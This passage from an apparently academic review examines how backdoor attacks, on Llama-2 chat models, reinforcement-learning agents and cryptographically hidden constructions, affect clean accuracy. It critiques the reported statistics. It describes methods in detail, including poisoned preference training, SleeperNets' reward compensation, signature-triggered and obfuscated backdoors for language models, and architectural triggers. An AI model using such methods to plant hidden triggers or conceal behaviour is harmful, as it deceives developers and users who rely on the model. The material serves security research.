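In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) show in much more detail how the loss depends on the attack. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to express a positive or negative opinion about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. They assume the attacker builds the model and can poison any share of the fine-tuning data, up to all of it.

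Two of their attacks, CBA and EmbedX, use particular words as triggers. The other three use the topic itself as the trigger. VPI trains the model on biased answers written by GPT-4, while plain fine-tuning uses biased answers derived from the Llama model. Preference training (direct preference optimization) uses pairs of answers to train the model to favour the biased answer over its usual one.

The table covers only the negative backdoors. The positive ones barely worked because the original model was already positive about all three topics. Each entry is the drop in MMLU accuracy from the original model's 46%, in percentage points, averaged over the three topics. The number in brackets is the average negativity of the triggered answers, which another language model scored from 0 to 1. The original model's negativity was 0.13.

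| Attack | Trigger | 5% poison | 33% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Words | 2.0 (0.12) | 2.0 (0.18) | 2.0 (0.22) | 2.0 (0.33) |
| EmbedX | Words | 1.0 (0.22) | 2.7 (0.22) | 2.7 (0.22) | 4.0 (0.22) |
| VPI | Topic | 0.0 (0.40) | 0.0 (0.36) | 0.0 (0.36) | 0.0 (0.39) |
| Plain fine-tuning | Topic | 2.3 (0.13) | 3.0 (0.15) | 2.3 (0.14) | 3.7 (0.42) |
| Preference training | Topic | 12.0 (0.33) | 9.3 (0.28) | 5.0 (0.23) | 15.0 (0.34) |
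| Preference training, bias added after the usual answer | Topic | 3.0 (0.18) | 4.0 (0.27) | 2.7 (0.29) | 3.7 (0.28) |

Das and colleagues published accuracies rounded to whole points, so differences of less than a point mean little.

The experiments include no comparison model fine-tuned in the same way without a backdoor, but some of their models can serve as one. At a 5% poisoning rate, the CBA model showed no measurable bias but had already lost two points. At 100%, the backdoor worked and the loss was the same. Within the precision of the rounded figures, the fine-tuning therefore explains all of CBA's loss.

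Plain fine-tuning allows the same comparison on two model sizes. The nine models trained at rates of 5%, 33% and 50% gave triggered answers about as negative as the original model's, so they had no working backdoor.

| MMLU accuracy (%) | Original model | Nine fine-tuned models with no working backdoor | Three with a working backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 46 | 43.4 | 42.3 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 52 | 49.3 | 48.0 |

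The working backdoors appear to lower accuracy by about four points compared with the original models. Fine-tuning alone accounts for more than two and a half of those points, leaving just over one for the backdoor. Even that may overstate the backdoor's effect, because the models with working backdoors were fine-tuned without benign examples, which could have caused the remaining loss.

With EmbedX, the loss in clean accuracy grew from one point to four as the poisoning rate rose, while the negativity of the answers stayed at 0.22. The extra poisoned data did not strengthen the backdoor, so an attacker who cared about clean accuracy would have had no reason to go above 5%.

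The training method seems to matter more than whether the trigger is a word or a topic, since the smallest and largest losses in the table both occurred with topic triggers. Das and colleagues suggest that VPI did best because GPT-4 wrote better training answers. This is plausible, but VPI also used its own training settings, and the researchers did not test the two explanations separately.

Preference training produced the only severe losses. Its models with a backdoor about Biden scored 21%, 23%, 41% and 19% at the four poisoning rates. The rise to 41% when half the data was poisoned suggests unstable training more than a steady effect of the poison. A model that had only forgotten what it knew should still score about 25% by guessing, so the model that scored 19% may have stopped giving usable answers, as the fine-tuned chatbots of Souly and colleagues sometimes did. When the biased text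 followed the model's usual answer instead of replacing it, accuracy fell by no more than six points on any of the three topics. The preferred answer then began with text the model would have written anyway, so the training had less to change.

In Das and colleagues' averages, more effective positive backdoors went with higher accuracy. A lower negativity score means a more effective positive backdoor, and VPI had the lowest score and the highest accuracy, while preference training had the highest score and the lowest accuracy. Das and colleagues instead conclude that more effective positive backdoors generally reduce accuracy more, based on a correlation of −0.68. That correlation seems to be negative because they used the raw negativity scores without reversing them for positive backdoors.

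Their tests of CROW, a defence that fine-tunes a suspect model further, lack the same control. The VPI models had lost nothing to the attack, but after CROW their average score fell from 46% to between 38% and 40%. Das and colleagues attribute such losses to the removal of the backdoor. However, they don't report how the original model scores after the same treatment, and it might lose just as much.

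### What a multiple-choice exam misses

An MMLU score depends only on which of four options the model picks, so a chatbot can keep its score while its written answers get worse. Ji and colleagues provide some evidence of how much worse they can get. They compared their attack with three others on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using five sets of harmful requests and an automatic classifier that judged whether each answer was safe. The table shows averages across the five sets.

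| Attack | Method | Unsafe answers with trigger (%) | Unsafe answers without trigger (%) | Non-empty answers without trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | Not given | 1.5 | Not given |
| Sleeper | Fine-tuning | 54 | 47 | 81 |
| Poison-RLHF | Poisoned human feedback | 75 | 58 | 34 |
| JailbreakEdit | Weight editing | 49 | 2 | 100 |
| bi-GRPO | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 3 | 100 |

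Without the trigger, the Poison-RLHF model gave no answer to about two thirds of the requests, which Ji and colleagues attribute to a flaw in the attack's reward signal. An exam that compares the probabilities of four letters might not reveal this problem, because the model can still rank the letters. The model's 58% unsafe rate is less reliable, because the classifier seems to have counted some empty answers as unsafe. On four of the five sets, the share of unsafe answers is larger than the share of non-empty ones.

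Fine-tuning had weakened the Sleeper model's refusals in general, so it answered harmful requests almost as readily without the trigger as with it. The attack is a version of the one in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which trained models with hidden behaviours that persisted through safety training. Ji and colleagues used a different implementation, model and dataset, so the backdoor's failure here is weak evidence about the models in the original study.

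Of the attacks in the table, JailbreakEdit, which edits the model's weights, did the least harm to clean behaviour. It left refusals almost intact and produced no empty answers, but its backdoor worked only about half the time. When it failed, the model had often begun by agreeing and then refused. *BadEdit* (2024) is an earlier weight-editing attack on language models. Reinforcement learning gave the best combination of backdoor success and preserved clean behaviour, according to the researchers who designed that attack.

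Even so, its averages hide a change that was not reflected in MMLU scores. On one set of requests, about misuse and addiction, the backdoored Llama model gave unsafe answers 12.1% of the time without the trigger, compared with 1.1% for the original, while its MMLU score fell by only 0.1 points. On the same requests, Qwen's rate of unsafe answers fell from 29.0% to 7.9%. Ji and colleagues count this as an improvement in safety. But a model that refused every request would get a perfect score, because the test does not measure whether the backdoored model also began to refuse harmless requests.

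Multiple-choice accuracy also ignores calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 90%, and after fine-tuning it gives that option 40% and each of the others 20%. It still picks the same answer and gets the same mark, although it is now much less sure. One common measure sorts the answers into groups by confidence and computes

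calibration error = Σ (n_g / n) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

where group g contains n_g of the n answers. Researchers could calculate this from the same MMLU run at almost no extra cost, as long as they save the probabilities.

A backdoor may also fire by accident. The trigger words that Das and colleagues used include "exactly", "honestly" and "balance", which all appear in ordinary prompts. CBA reduces the risk by requiring several trigger words at once. If the trigger is a topic, such as OpenAI, the backdoor should fire on every ordinary question about it, and the user gets a biased answer. MMLU contains few such questions and its score depends only on the chosen letter, so a hostile paragraph about a company would not affect the score.

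Testing whether a backdoor fires by accident takes many ordinary prompts. If it never fires in n independent tests, its true rate of accidental firing could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 prompts without a misfire, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 bad answers a day for a service that handles a million prompts a day.

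## Reinforcement-learning agents: the cost in return

A reinforcement-learning agent produces its own training data by acting, whereas classifiers and language models usually learn from examples collected beforehand. At each step the agent observes a state, such as the current frame of a video game, chooses an action and receives a reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

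Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so most training methods also estimate the value V of each state, meaning the return the agent can expect from there on. If an action earns a reward r and leads to a state s, then

worth of the action = r + γ V(s)

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

An attacker adds a backdoor by putting a trigger into some of the agent's observations and changing the rewards that follow, so that a target action looks best. Some attackers also override the agent's actions.

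Poisoning can damage a reinforcement-learning agent's ordinary behaviour in more ways than a classifier's. A false reward changes the value the agent assigns to the state before it, then to the state before that, so it can change decisions in states that never contained the trigger. Cui, Han and colleagues (2023) point out in *BadRL* that poisoning one step of online training also affects the data the agent collects later, which doesn't happen when an agent learns from a fixed dataset.

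Any loss is also harder to measure because return varies so much between training runs. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained five agents without poison on the video game Pacman. The agents' average score was 629, with a standard deviation of 237.

### How a bonus changes a clean decision

Suppose an agent starts at a fork. Turning left earns 10 points and ends the episode. Turning right earns nothing at first but leads to a room where the agent earns 9 points and the episode ends. With γ = 1, turning left is better by one point.

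An attacker now shows the trigger in the room on 10% of visits. On those visits, the target action earns 20 points and any other action loses 20. The agent learns to take the target action when it sees the trigger, so turning right is worth

0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 20 = 10.1

and the agent turns right at the fork, where there is no trigger. In a clean test it earns 9 points instead of 10. A network with unlimited capacity would make the same choice, because the poisoned rewards really do favour it.

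A low poisoning rate gives some protection. If the trigger appeared on only 1% of visits, the bonus would have to exceed 109 points to change the decision.

The attacker can also remove the side effect by changing the reward one step earlier. Whenever the agent turns right and is about to see the trigger, the attacker adds 9 − 20 = −11 points to the reward for that turn. The visit is then worth −11 + 20 = 9 points, the same as a clean visit, so turning left is best again. Inside the room, the target action still earns 40 points more than any other, so the backdoor remains.

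### The compensation argument in SleeperNets

*SleeperNets* generalises this compensation to any task. Let s be a clean state, s* the same state with the trigger, and V the value of a state under the current policy and the poisoned rewards. The attacker leaves the reward r unchanged on steps between clean states and makes two changes elsewhere:

reward in a triggered state = (1 for the target action, 0 otherwise) − γ V(next state)

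reward for a step from a clean state into s* = r − γ V(s*) + γ V(s)

In a triggered state, an action's value is its reward plus γ V(next state). This second term cancels the γ V(next state) subtracted from the reward, which leaves a value of 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. The best policy therefore always takes the target action in these states, whatever harm it does later.

A step from a clean state into s* is worth

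r − γ V(s*) + γ V(s) + γ V(s*) = r + γ V(s)

which is exactly what the step would be worth if the trigger did not appear. The values of clean states therefore satisfy the same equations as in the original task. With γ below 1, those equations have only one solution, so every policy has the same value in clean states with or without the poison. The best clean policy is still the best one.

The proof assumes that triggered states never occur naturally and that each corresponds to exactly one clean state. The trigger must appear at random, regardless of what the agent does, and the attacker must know the value of every state under the current policy. In practice, the attacker estimates these values from completed episodes. The theorems concern the best policy but don't guarantee that training will find it. The compensating rewards can be very large, which may make learning harder.

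Fixed rewards have no such guarantee. The paper's counterexample has a fast and a slow path to the same finish, and the slow path passes through one extra state where the trigger may appear. If the poisoning rate is β, the bonus c and the reward at the finish F, the slow path becomes better when

βc > (1 − γ)F

that is, when the expected bonus from the extra state outweighs the cost of finishing one step later. With c = F and γ = 0.99, a poisoning rate just above 1% is enough. A fixed bonus can also fail to produce a backdoor, because an agent may give up one bonus to reach states that offer more of them.

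### The first Atari attacks

Despite this weakness, the earliest attack used fixed rewards, and *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) reported that it caused no loss in clean performance. The attack was tested on agents trained to play six Atari games, with a reward of 1 for the target action in triggered states and −1 for any other action. With 20,000 of 80 million training states poisoned (0.025%), the agents took the target action 99 to 100% of the time when triggered.

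The condition above suggests why the damage was small. The bonus averages at most 0.00025 per step, while ordinary rewards in these experiments also range from −1 to 1. Such a small bonus should change a clean decision only when two choices are almost equally good.

Kiourti and colleagues show clean scores only in plots, but they give figures for how long the agents survive in Breakout, which only partly determines the score. Without the trigger, the ordinary agent lasted 613 steps on average before losing a life, and the three backdoored agents lasted 621, 660 and 741. The standard deviations range from 364 to 549 steps. With so much variation, detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 360 trials of each agent, and the paper gives neither the number of trials nor the number of training runs.

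The BadRL attack poisons even less, about 0.003% of training steps. It selects the states where the target action would do the most harm and designs a trigger for each, so that learning the backdoor changes the network's weights in a similar direction to learning the game. Cui and colleagues argue that heavier poisoning damages the agent's ordinary play, and report that BadRL did not damage it on Breakout.

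### Three training runs in six environments

*SleeperNets* includes a comparison with simplified versions of both attacks. TrojDRL-W cannot override the agent's actions, and BadRL-M uses a hand-made trigger. The environments include a motorway merge, a robot car that avoids obstacles, and simulated bitcoin trading. The table gives return as a percentage of the baseline, with its standard deviation and, in brackets, the attack success rate in per cent.

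| Environment | Poisoning budget | SleeperNets | TrojDRL-W | BadRL-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 99.0 ± 0.4 (100) | 91.4 ± 3.6 (57) | 100 ± 0.0 (0.2) |
| Safety Car | 0.5% | 96.5 ± 25.4 (100) | 81.3 ± 30.9 (87) | 83.6 ± 38.8 (71) |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100 ± 18.5 (100) | 100 ± 13.4 (98) | 100 ± 11.5 (39) |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 97.0 ± 6.3 (100) | 26.6 ± 26.1 (73) | 98.1 ± 9.9 (44) |
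| Breakout | 0.03% | 100 ± 24.1 (100) | 97.7 ± 12.2 (100) | 84.4 ± 6.7 (99) |
| Q*bert | 0.03% | 100 ± 12.9 (100) | 100 ± 10.2 (98) | 100 ± 12.6 (47) |

The paper concludes that SleeperNets agents perform at least 96.5% as well as unpoisoned ones, but each average covers only three random seeds. If the baseline also had three runs and the same spread, a loss would have to exceed about 2.3 standard deviations to be detectable. That threshold is 58 percentage points in Safety Car and 0.9 in Highway Merge, so the one-point loss in Highway Merge may be real.

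Even that calculation depends on a spread estimated from three runs. The paper's tables list four different standard deviations (1.9, 3.6, 7.9 and 17.6 points) for what appears to be a single TrojDRL-W experiment in Highway Merge, with the same success rate each time.

The reporting also favours small losses. The researchers tried at least two bonus sizes per attack and reported the best result. They set the larger size to the highest value at which the two older attacks did not significantly reduce return. They also capped ratios at 100%, which hides how far poisoned agents exceeded the baseline by chance.

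The danger of a fixed bonus is clearest in Car Racing, where doubling TrojDRL-W's bonus from 5 to 10 raised its success rate from 18% to 73% but cut return from 96% to 27% of the baseline.

Part of that fall may come from the triggers themselves rather than from worse performance on the clean task. The researchers measured return during training, when TrojDRL-W shows the trigger to the agent as it plays. An agent that has learned the backdoor will sometimes respond by taking the harmful action and losing reward. SleeperNets adds its triggers to the record after the episode has ended, so its return does not include this effect.

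The researchers also varied the poisoning budget in Highway Merge. The labels of the two older attacks seem to be swapped in the paper's results table, so the TrojDRL-W figures below follow the paper's text.

| Poisoning budget | SleeperNets return (%) | Attack success (%) | TrojDRL-W return (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9 ± 0.0 | 1 | 98.9 ± 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.25% | 98.8 ± 1.8 | 95 | 97.1 ± 2.6 | 5 |
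| 0.5% | 99.1 ± 0.3 | 100 | 88.7 ± 17.6 | 57 |
| 1% | 96.5 ± 7.9 | 100 | 82.4 ± 21.2 | 73 |
| 2.5% | 98.0 ± 2.2 | 100 | 89.1 ± 9.1 | 92 |
| 5% | 77.4 ± 36.3 | 100 | 64.8 ± 12.2 | 84 |

With perfect compensation, SleeperNets should cause no loss at any budget. At a 5% budget, its average return fell by more than a fifth, but the standard deviation was very large. Two runs at about 98% and one at about 35% would produce these figures, so perhaps one training run collapsed while the others were unharmed. An attacker would have no reason to use a 5% budget, since the backdoor already worked every time at 0.5%.

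### Attacks that avoid large rewards

Later attacks are designed to avoid large false rewards. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces an attack that keeps altered rewards within set limits, and reports complete success with minimal effect on the agent's task performance. *TooBadRL* (2025) optimises the trigger instead. In tests of three training algorithms across nine environments, it reports success rates of up to 99.9% and normal performance close to that of clean agents.

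Rathbun and colleagues go further with Daze, in which the attacker supplies the simulator and can neither see nor change the rewards. If the agent ignores the trigger, the simulator makes it act at random for a while. If the agent takes the target action, it continues from the same state without the trigger. Taking the target action therefore earns no bonus, and a triggered state has the same value as the clean version of that state. The best policy under this attack is also best in the clean task, provided that acting at random is never optimal.

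The researchers compared Daze with older attacks, including Q-Incept, the 2025 inception attack, using five seeds per method. Half Cheetah, Hopper and Reacher are simulated bodies with continuous controls, and the researchers poisoned these tasks at 1%. Intersection and Waiter are simulated robot tasks, and the last four are Atari games poisoned at 0.3%. The table shows return, with the percentage success rate in brackets.

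| Environment | No poison | Daze | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | Q-Incept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 1,736 ± 95 | 1,628 ± 100 (92) | 1,511 ± 92 (3) | 604 ± 322 (20) | Not tested |
| Hopper | 2,085 ± 287 | 2,322 ± 345 (94) | 1,932 ± 535 (8) | 985 ± 99 (26) | Not tested |
| Reacher | −5.4 ± 1.5 | −5.1 ± 0.7 (99) | −5.3 ± 0.5 (0) | −15.8 ± 1.5 (66) | Not tested |
| Intersection | 238 ± 2 | 227 ± 14 (92) | 159 ± 138 (100) | 224 ± 14 (66) | Not tested |
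| Waiter | 441 ± 19 | 393 ± 89 (93) | 404 ± 57 (75) | 375 ± 131 (5) | Not tested |
| Q*bert | 17,322 ± 1,773 | 18,052 ± 883 (99) | 17,194 ± 1,676 (100) | 17,113 ± 1,465 (88) | 17,749 ± 1,380 (100) |
| Frogger | 380 ± 89 | 480 ± 88 (100) | 477 ± 105 (100) | 373 ± 13 (96) | 438 ± 10 (99) |
| Pacman | 629 ± 237 | 592 ± 169 (99) | 525 ± 126 (100) | 428 ± 56 (99) | 457 ± 87 (100) |
| Breakout | 477 ± 9 | 466 ± 31 (98) | 490 ± 26 (100) | 495 ± 59 (99) | 456 ± 20 (100) |

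With five runs on each side, a difference in return has to exceed about 1.5 times the typical standard deviation to be distinguishable from chance. Only four of the 31 differences between poisoned and unpoisoned agents clearly exceed that threshold. All four are losses, three with TrojDRL on the three simulated bodies and one with SleeperNets on Half Cheetah.

These losses seem to come from the disturbed rewards rather than a shortage of capacity, since the attack that installed its backdoor most reliably did the least harm. On Half Cheetah, SleeperNets reduced the return by 13% although its backdoor worked only 3% of the time, and TrojDRL reduced it by 65% with a success rate of 20%. At the same poisoning rate, Daze installed a backdoor that worked 92% of the time and reduced the return by 6%, which is within the noise. Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt SleeperNets and TrojDRL to continuous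 controls, so the originals might do better in tasks they were designed for.

Rathbun and colleagues say Daze causes no drop in return on the simulated bodies, but the 95% interval for Half Cheetah runs from a gain of about 2% to a loss of about 14%, so a substantial loss remains possible. They also suggest that Daze's random actions make Atari agents more robust, which would explain its high average scores, but none of the gains in score exceeds the noise.

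In Pacman, the agents poisoned by the four attacks all scored below the baseline, by 6 to 32%. The baseline may have been high by chance. If the poisoned agents' scores varied as much as the clean agents' did, five runs would be enough to detect a loss only if it exceeded half the score.

### Agents that learn by imitation

Some backdoored agents never learn from poisoned rewards. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) trains one agent to win a two-player game and another to lose it quickly, then trains a single network to copy the winner in ordinary games and the loser after the trigger. The trigger is an action by the opponent, in this case standing still. Because the copying is supervised learning, no poisoned reward can spread to earlier states.

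| Game | Baseline wins (%) | Backdoored, no trigger (%) | Backdoored, with trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 51.0 | 49.9 | 23.8 |
| Run to Goal, humans | 47.4 | 47.1 | 9.9 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5 | 49.9 | 17.0 |
| Sumo | 35.5 | 28.1 | 10.9 |

Wang and colleagues simulated 1,000 games per environment and trained the network three times. They call the clean results comparable to the baseline. In three of the games, the differences are well within the roughly four points that chance can produce, but in Sumo the win rate fell by 7.4 points. The Sumo baseline may be somewhat high by chance, since two equally good normal agents should win equally often, and one won 35.5% of games and lost 30.1%. The backdoored agent's win rate is still 4.7 points below the average of those two figures, which is more than the noise from the games.

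The missing wins became ties, which rose from 34.4% to 42.2%. This may be because normal opponents sometimes stand still in Sumo and set off the backdoor by accident. If that happened in about a third of games, we would expect roughly 27% wins and 41% ties, close to what the researchers observed. Imperfect copying could also explain the loss. To separate the two explanations, they would have needed a network trained to copy only ordinary games.

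An agent that learns only from recordings can tolerate much more poisoned data. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) added a small red patch to frames in which an expert driver accelerated and kept the correct action labels. Altering 5% of those frames, or 2.31% of the dataset, gave the attacker almost complete control of the agent. Average reward over five seeds stayed largely stable until the altered share of those frames passed 70 to 80%, and it collapsed at 100%. The paper attributes the collapse to unstable training, but a simpler explanation is that no clean examples of accelerating remained, as in the image attacks that altered every picture of the target class.

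## Constructions that leave clean behaviour unchanged by proof or by design

Every accuracy loss described so far was measured, and measurement can only show that a loss is below a limit set by noise. An attacker who builds the backdoor by hand can sometimes prove that it almost never changes the answer to a clean input.

### A check that clean inputs almost never pass

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, begin with a simple version that works for any finished network N. The attacker picks n yes-or-no properties of the input and a secret string of n random bits. The new network N′ gives the attacker's output if every property matches its secret bit, and otherwise gives N's output. For any fixed clean input x, each property matches with probability one half, so

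Pr[N′(x) ≠ N(x)] ≤ 2⁻ⁿ

where the probability is over the attacker's choice of secret. With n = 128, the chance that even one answer changes on a test of 10,000 pictures is at most 10,000 × 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁵.

This bound needs no unproved assumption. But anyone who inspects N′ can read the secret, and anyone who sees enough triggered inputs can work it out. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the secret string with a digital signature, a standard way to prove who wrote a message. Only the owner of a secret key can feasibly sign messages, but anyone with the matching public key can check a signature.

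The backdoored classifier h̃ treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature:

h̃(x) = the attacker's output if x contains a valid signature, and h(x) otherwise

where h is the original classifier. The network stores only the public key. Even someone who reads all the weights cannot feasibly find an input on which h̃ and h differ.

### Why the loss is negligible

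Let q be the probability that a random clean input happens to contain a valid signature. The two classifiers agree on every other input, so

clean accuracy of h − clean accuracy of h̃ ≤ q

A forger without the secret key could draw a clean input at random and submit its two parts as a message and a signature, which would succeed with probability q. If the signature scheme is secure, any efficient forger has only a negligible chance of success, so q must be negligible. The argument assumes that the forger can draw clean inputs efficiently and that the clean data do not depend on the secret key.

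"Negligible" has an exact meaning here. A function ε(n) is negligible if, for every polynomial p,

ε(n) < 1/p(n) for all sufficiently large n

The security parameter n sets the length of the keys and signatures. The function 2⁻ⁿ is negligible in n, but 1/n¹⁰ is not.

The definition describes what happens as n grows, so it gives no figure for any particular key length. For example, a function that equals 1 until n reaches a million and 2⁻ⁿ after that is negligible. To calculate the accuracy loss, we have to estimate how hard a given scheme is to break at a given key length. If a single attempt at forgery succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, the loss is below 10⁻³⁶ percentage points.

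The bound also rules out a large loss hidden in one class, like the 12-point fall on speed-limit signs in Gu and colleagues' experiments. If a class makes up a share s of the clean inputs, accuracy on it can fall by at most q/s, or 10q for one of ten equal classes. The random seed doesn't matter either, because h̃ contains h itself, not a retrained copy.

The backdoor still makes the network larger and adds computation. With suitable signature schemes, the check fits into a four-layer network that runs alongside the original, so a network with more than four layers gets wider but no deeper.

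Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any network so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent never changes it. The rebuilt network contains three copies of the original. Its clean accuracy is identical, so a test of clean accuracy would not reveal that users can no longer fine-tune it for a new task.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

The second construction adds nothing to the network. It applies to random-feature models, a simple kind of network with one hidden layer. For an input x, hidden unit i computes

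φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

and the network classifies x by the sign of Σ wᵢφᵢ(x). The trainer draws the vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ at random and leaves them alone. Training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ.

An honest trainer draws each gᵢ from a normal distribution. The attacker draws it from a distribution that looks normal but hides a pattern: for a secret vector s, the product gᵢ · s is almost always very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to an input then shifts each cosine by half a cycle, so that

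φᵢ(x + s) ≈ −φᵢ(x)

and the classification flips. The attacker does everything else honestly, using the user's own training data.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one, even with access to all the weights and training data. They assume that at least one of two standard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard even for quantum computers.

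This gives a different guarantee about clean accuracy. There is no original network to compare with, because the attacker's numbers are there from the start. Consider instead a test that draws one clean example and checks whether the network classifies it correctly. The probability of a correct answer is the network's expected clean accuracy, averaged over training runs. If that average differed noticeably between honest and backdoored networks, this one-example test would help to tell them apart, which contradicts the proof. Therefore

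|expected clean accuracy, honest − expected clean accuracy, backdoored| ≤ a negligible amount

The two kinds of network are equally accurate on average, but a backdoored network can differ from an honest one by as much as two networks trained from different random seeds normally do. With the signature check, the two classifiers agree on practically every input.

An attacker who hides the backdoor in the weights can lose exclusive use of it, because anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract to find s and then trigger the backdoor on other inputs. With the signature version, seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone trigger the backdoor on new ones. The second construction also covers only particular models. Goldwasser and colleagues give another version for networks with one random hidden layer of ReLU units, a more common type of neuron, but they describe the approach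 as a proof of concept. They leave open whether such a backdoor could survive gradient descent, which ordinary networks go through after their weights are set randomly.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) prove in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a general network from someone who reads all its weights, if honest developers also obfuscate their networks before releasing them. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can make sense of its code. The proof assumes a strong theoretical form, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can distinguish their obfuscated versions.

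The attacker turns the trained network into a logical circuit, adds a check for a secret password, obfuscates the circuit and turns it back into a network. The circuit stores only a scrambled 2λ-bit string computed from the λ-bit password. If that string were truly random instead, then with probability at least 1 − 2^(−λ) no password would work, because at most 2^λ of the 2^(2λ) possible strings can be computed from a password. The circuit would then behave exactly like the original, and obfuscated versions of the two would be indistinguishable. No efficient test can tell the scrambled string from a random one, so none can tell the backdoored circuit from an obfuscated copy of the original.

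The one-example test again shows that the backdoor lowers expected clean accuracy by at most a negligible amount, but only relative to an honestly obfuscated network. Obfuscation introduces a small error of its own. Rounding each input number to k bits changes the network's output by at most

L / 2ᵏ

where L limits how fast the output can change with the input. Converting the circuit back into a network adds an error of the same order. Only inputs whose score is about that close to the decision threshold can change class. An honest developer's network has the same error, so a fair comparison would not count it as a cost of the backdoor.

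For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume a way to hide a secret message in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning, which they illustrate only with a toy example based on deliberate spelling mistakes. The model they describe contains an honest language model and a malicious one, and the hidden message switches it from the honest model to the malicious one. They call their constructions purely theoretical and did not build a working example.

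In 2024, Draguns and colleagues used a more direct method, building circuits for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports that they write the check directly into the weights, so the network doesn't have to learn it during training.

### A silent module beside the network

Designers without a cryptographic proof can still try to make the added part do nothing on clean inputs. *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes TrojanNet, an attack that attaches a module of 32 neurons to a finished classifier and leaves the original weights unchanged. The attacker trains the module to recognise small black-and-white patterns in one part of the picture and to output zeros for anything else. The module has about 0.01% as many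 parameters as VGG16.

A final layer combines the module's output with y, the original network's list of class probabilities. When the module outputs zeros, the result is

softmax((1 − α) y / τ)

where α, between 0.5 and 1, sets the module's influence and τ is a scaling constant. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities and keeps their order. The most probable class therefore stays the most probable, and clean accuracy cannot change. Tang and colleagues report a 100% success rate and no effect on the original tasks.

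The probabilities do change, however. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives its chosen class a probability of 90% and spreads the rest evenly. With τ = 0.1, the value Tang and colleagues chose, this formula reduces the 90% to less than 9% for any permitted α. With ten classes, the probability can stay at about 90%. A user who sends low-confidence pictures to a person for checking would notice the change with 1,000 classes, even though accuracy was the same.

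The module's inactivity on clean images is also an empirical finding rather than a proven one. Its full version treats 4,368 of the 65,536 possible patterns, or one in 15, as triggers, so random black-and-white squares would often activate it. It stays inactive on ordinary photographs because they rarely contain such patterns. The bound for the secret string, by contrast, holds for any data chosen without knowledge of the secret.

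Tang and colleagues designed a separate module partly because inserting many backdoors by data poisoning harmed performance on the main task in their preliminary experiments. Schneider and colleagues later poisoned a network with 1,000 working triggers and found no clear loss, so such harm is not inevitable.

### A trigger detector in the architecture

Most attackers in earlier experiments changed a network's weights. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, change its architecture instead. They add a path that carries the original picture past most of the network to a late layer. Ideally, the path adds nothing when the picture is clean and a large signal when it contains the trigger. Because the path is part of the architecture, the backdoor remains even if the user discards the weights and retrains the network from scratch. *BadNets*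 excluded such changes on the grounds that the user specifies the architecture, but many users copy a published design. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, treats these backdoors as a separate class from those in data or weights.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues first built a detector for a small white square, but other white areas in clean pictures could also set it off. Their second detector responded to black and white pixels close together, and clean accuracy improved. The researchers built the detector themselves, so they knew what it responded to. Their result gives some support to the explanation suggested earlier for the BackdoorBench results, that a small white patch lowers accuracy because clean pictures contain similar patches.

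They compared the improved version with two other backdoors on CIFAR-10, using VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG16.

| Backdoor | Clean accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Accuracy with trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | None | 77.8 |
| Data poisoning (BadNets) | 81.2 | 0.2 | 10.1 |
| Hand-edited weights | 77.0 | 4.4 | 19.6 |
| Architectural | 80.2 | 1.2 | 10.0 |

At this level of accuracy, a single unpaired comparison can detect a difference of about 1.1 points, so the architectural drop barely exceeds the noise. But each row describes one network selected from 50. Bober-Irizar and colleagues chose the one with the highest ratio of clean accuracy to accuracy with the trigger, among those with at least 75% clean accuracy.

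That rule affects the rows differently. Networks that put every triggered picture in the same class all score exactly 10% on those pictures, so the one with the best clean accuracy has the highest ratio. Among networks without a backdoor, the rule favours one that the trigger happens to confuse. The average architectural network may therefore lose more than 1.2 points.

Retraining the network may also reduce its clean accuracy. Bober-Irizar and colleagues retrained their architecture on a dataset of faces and describe the drop as modest. They also found that, with some designs, the network learned to cancel the backdoor during training. A detector meant to stay inactive can still activate by mistake.

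### Overwriting part of the network

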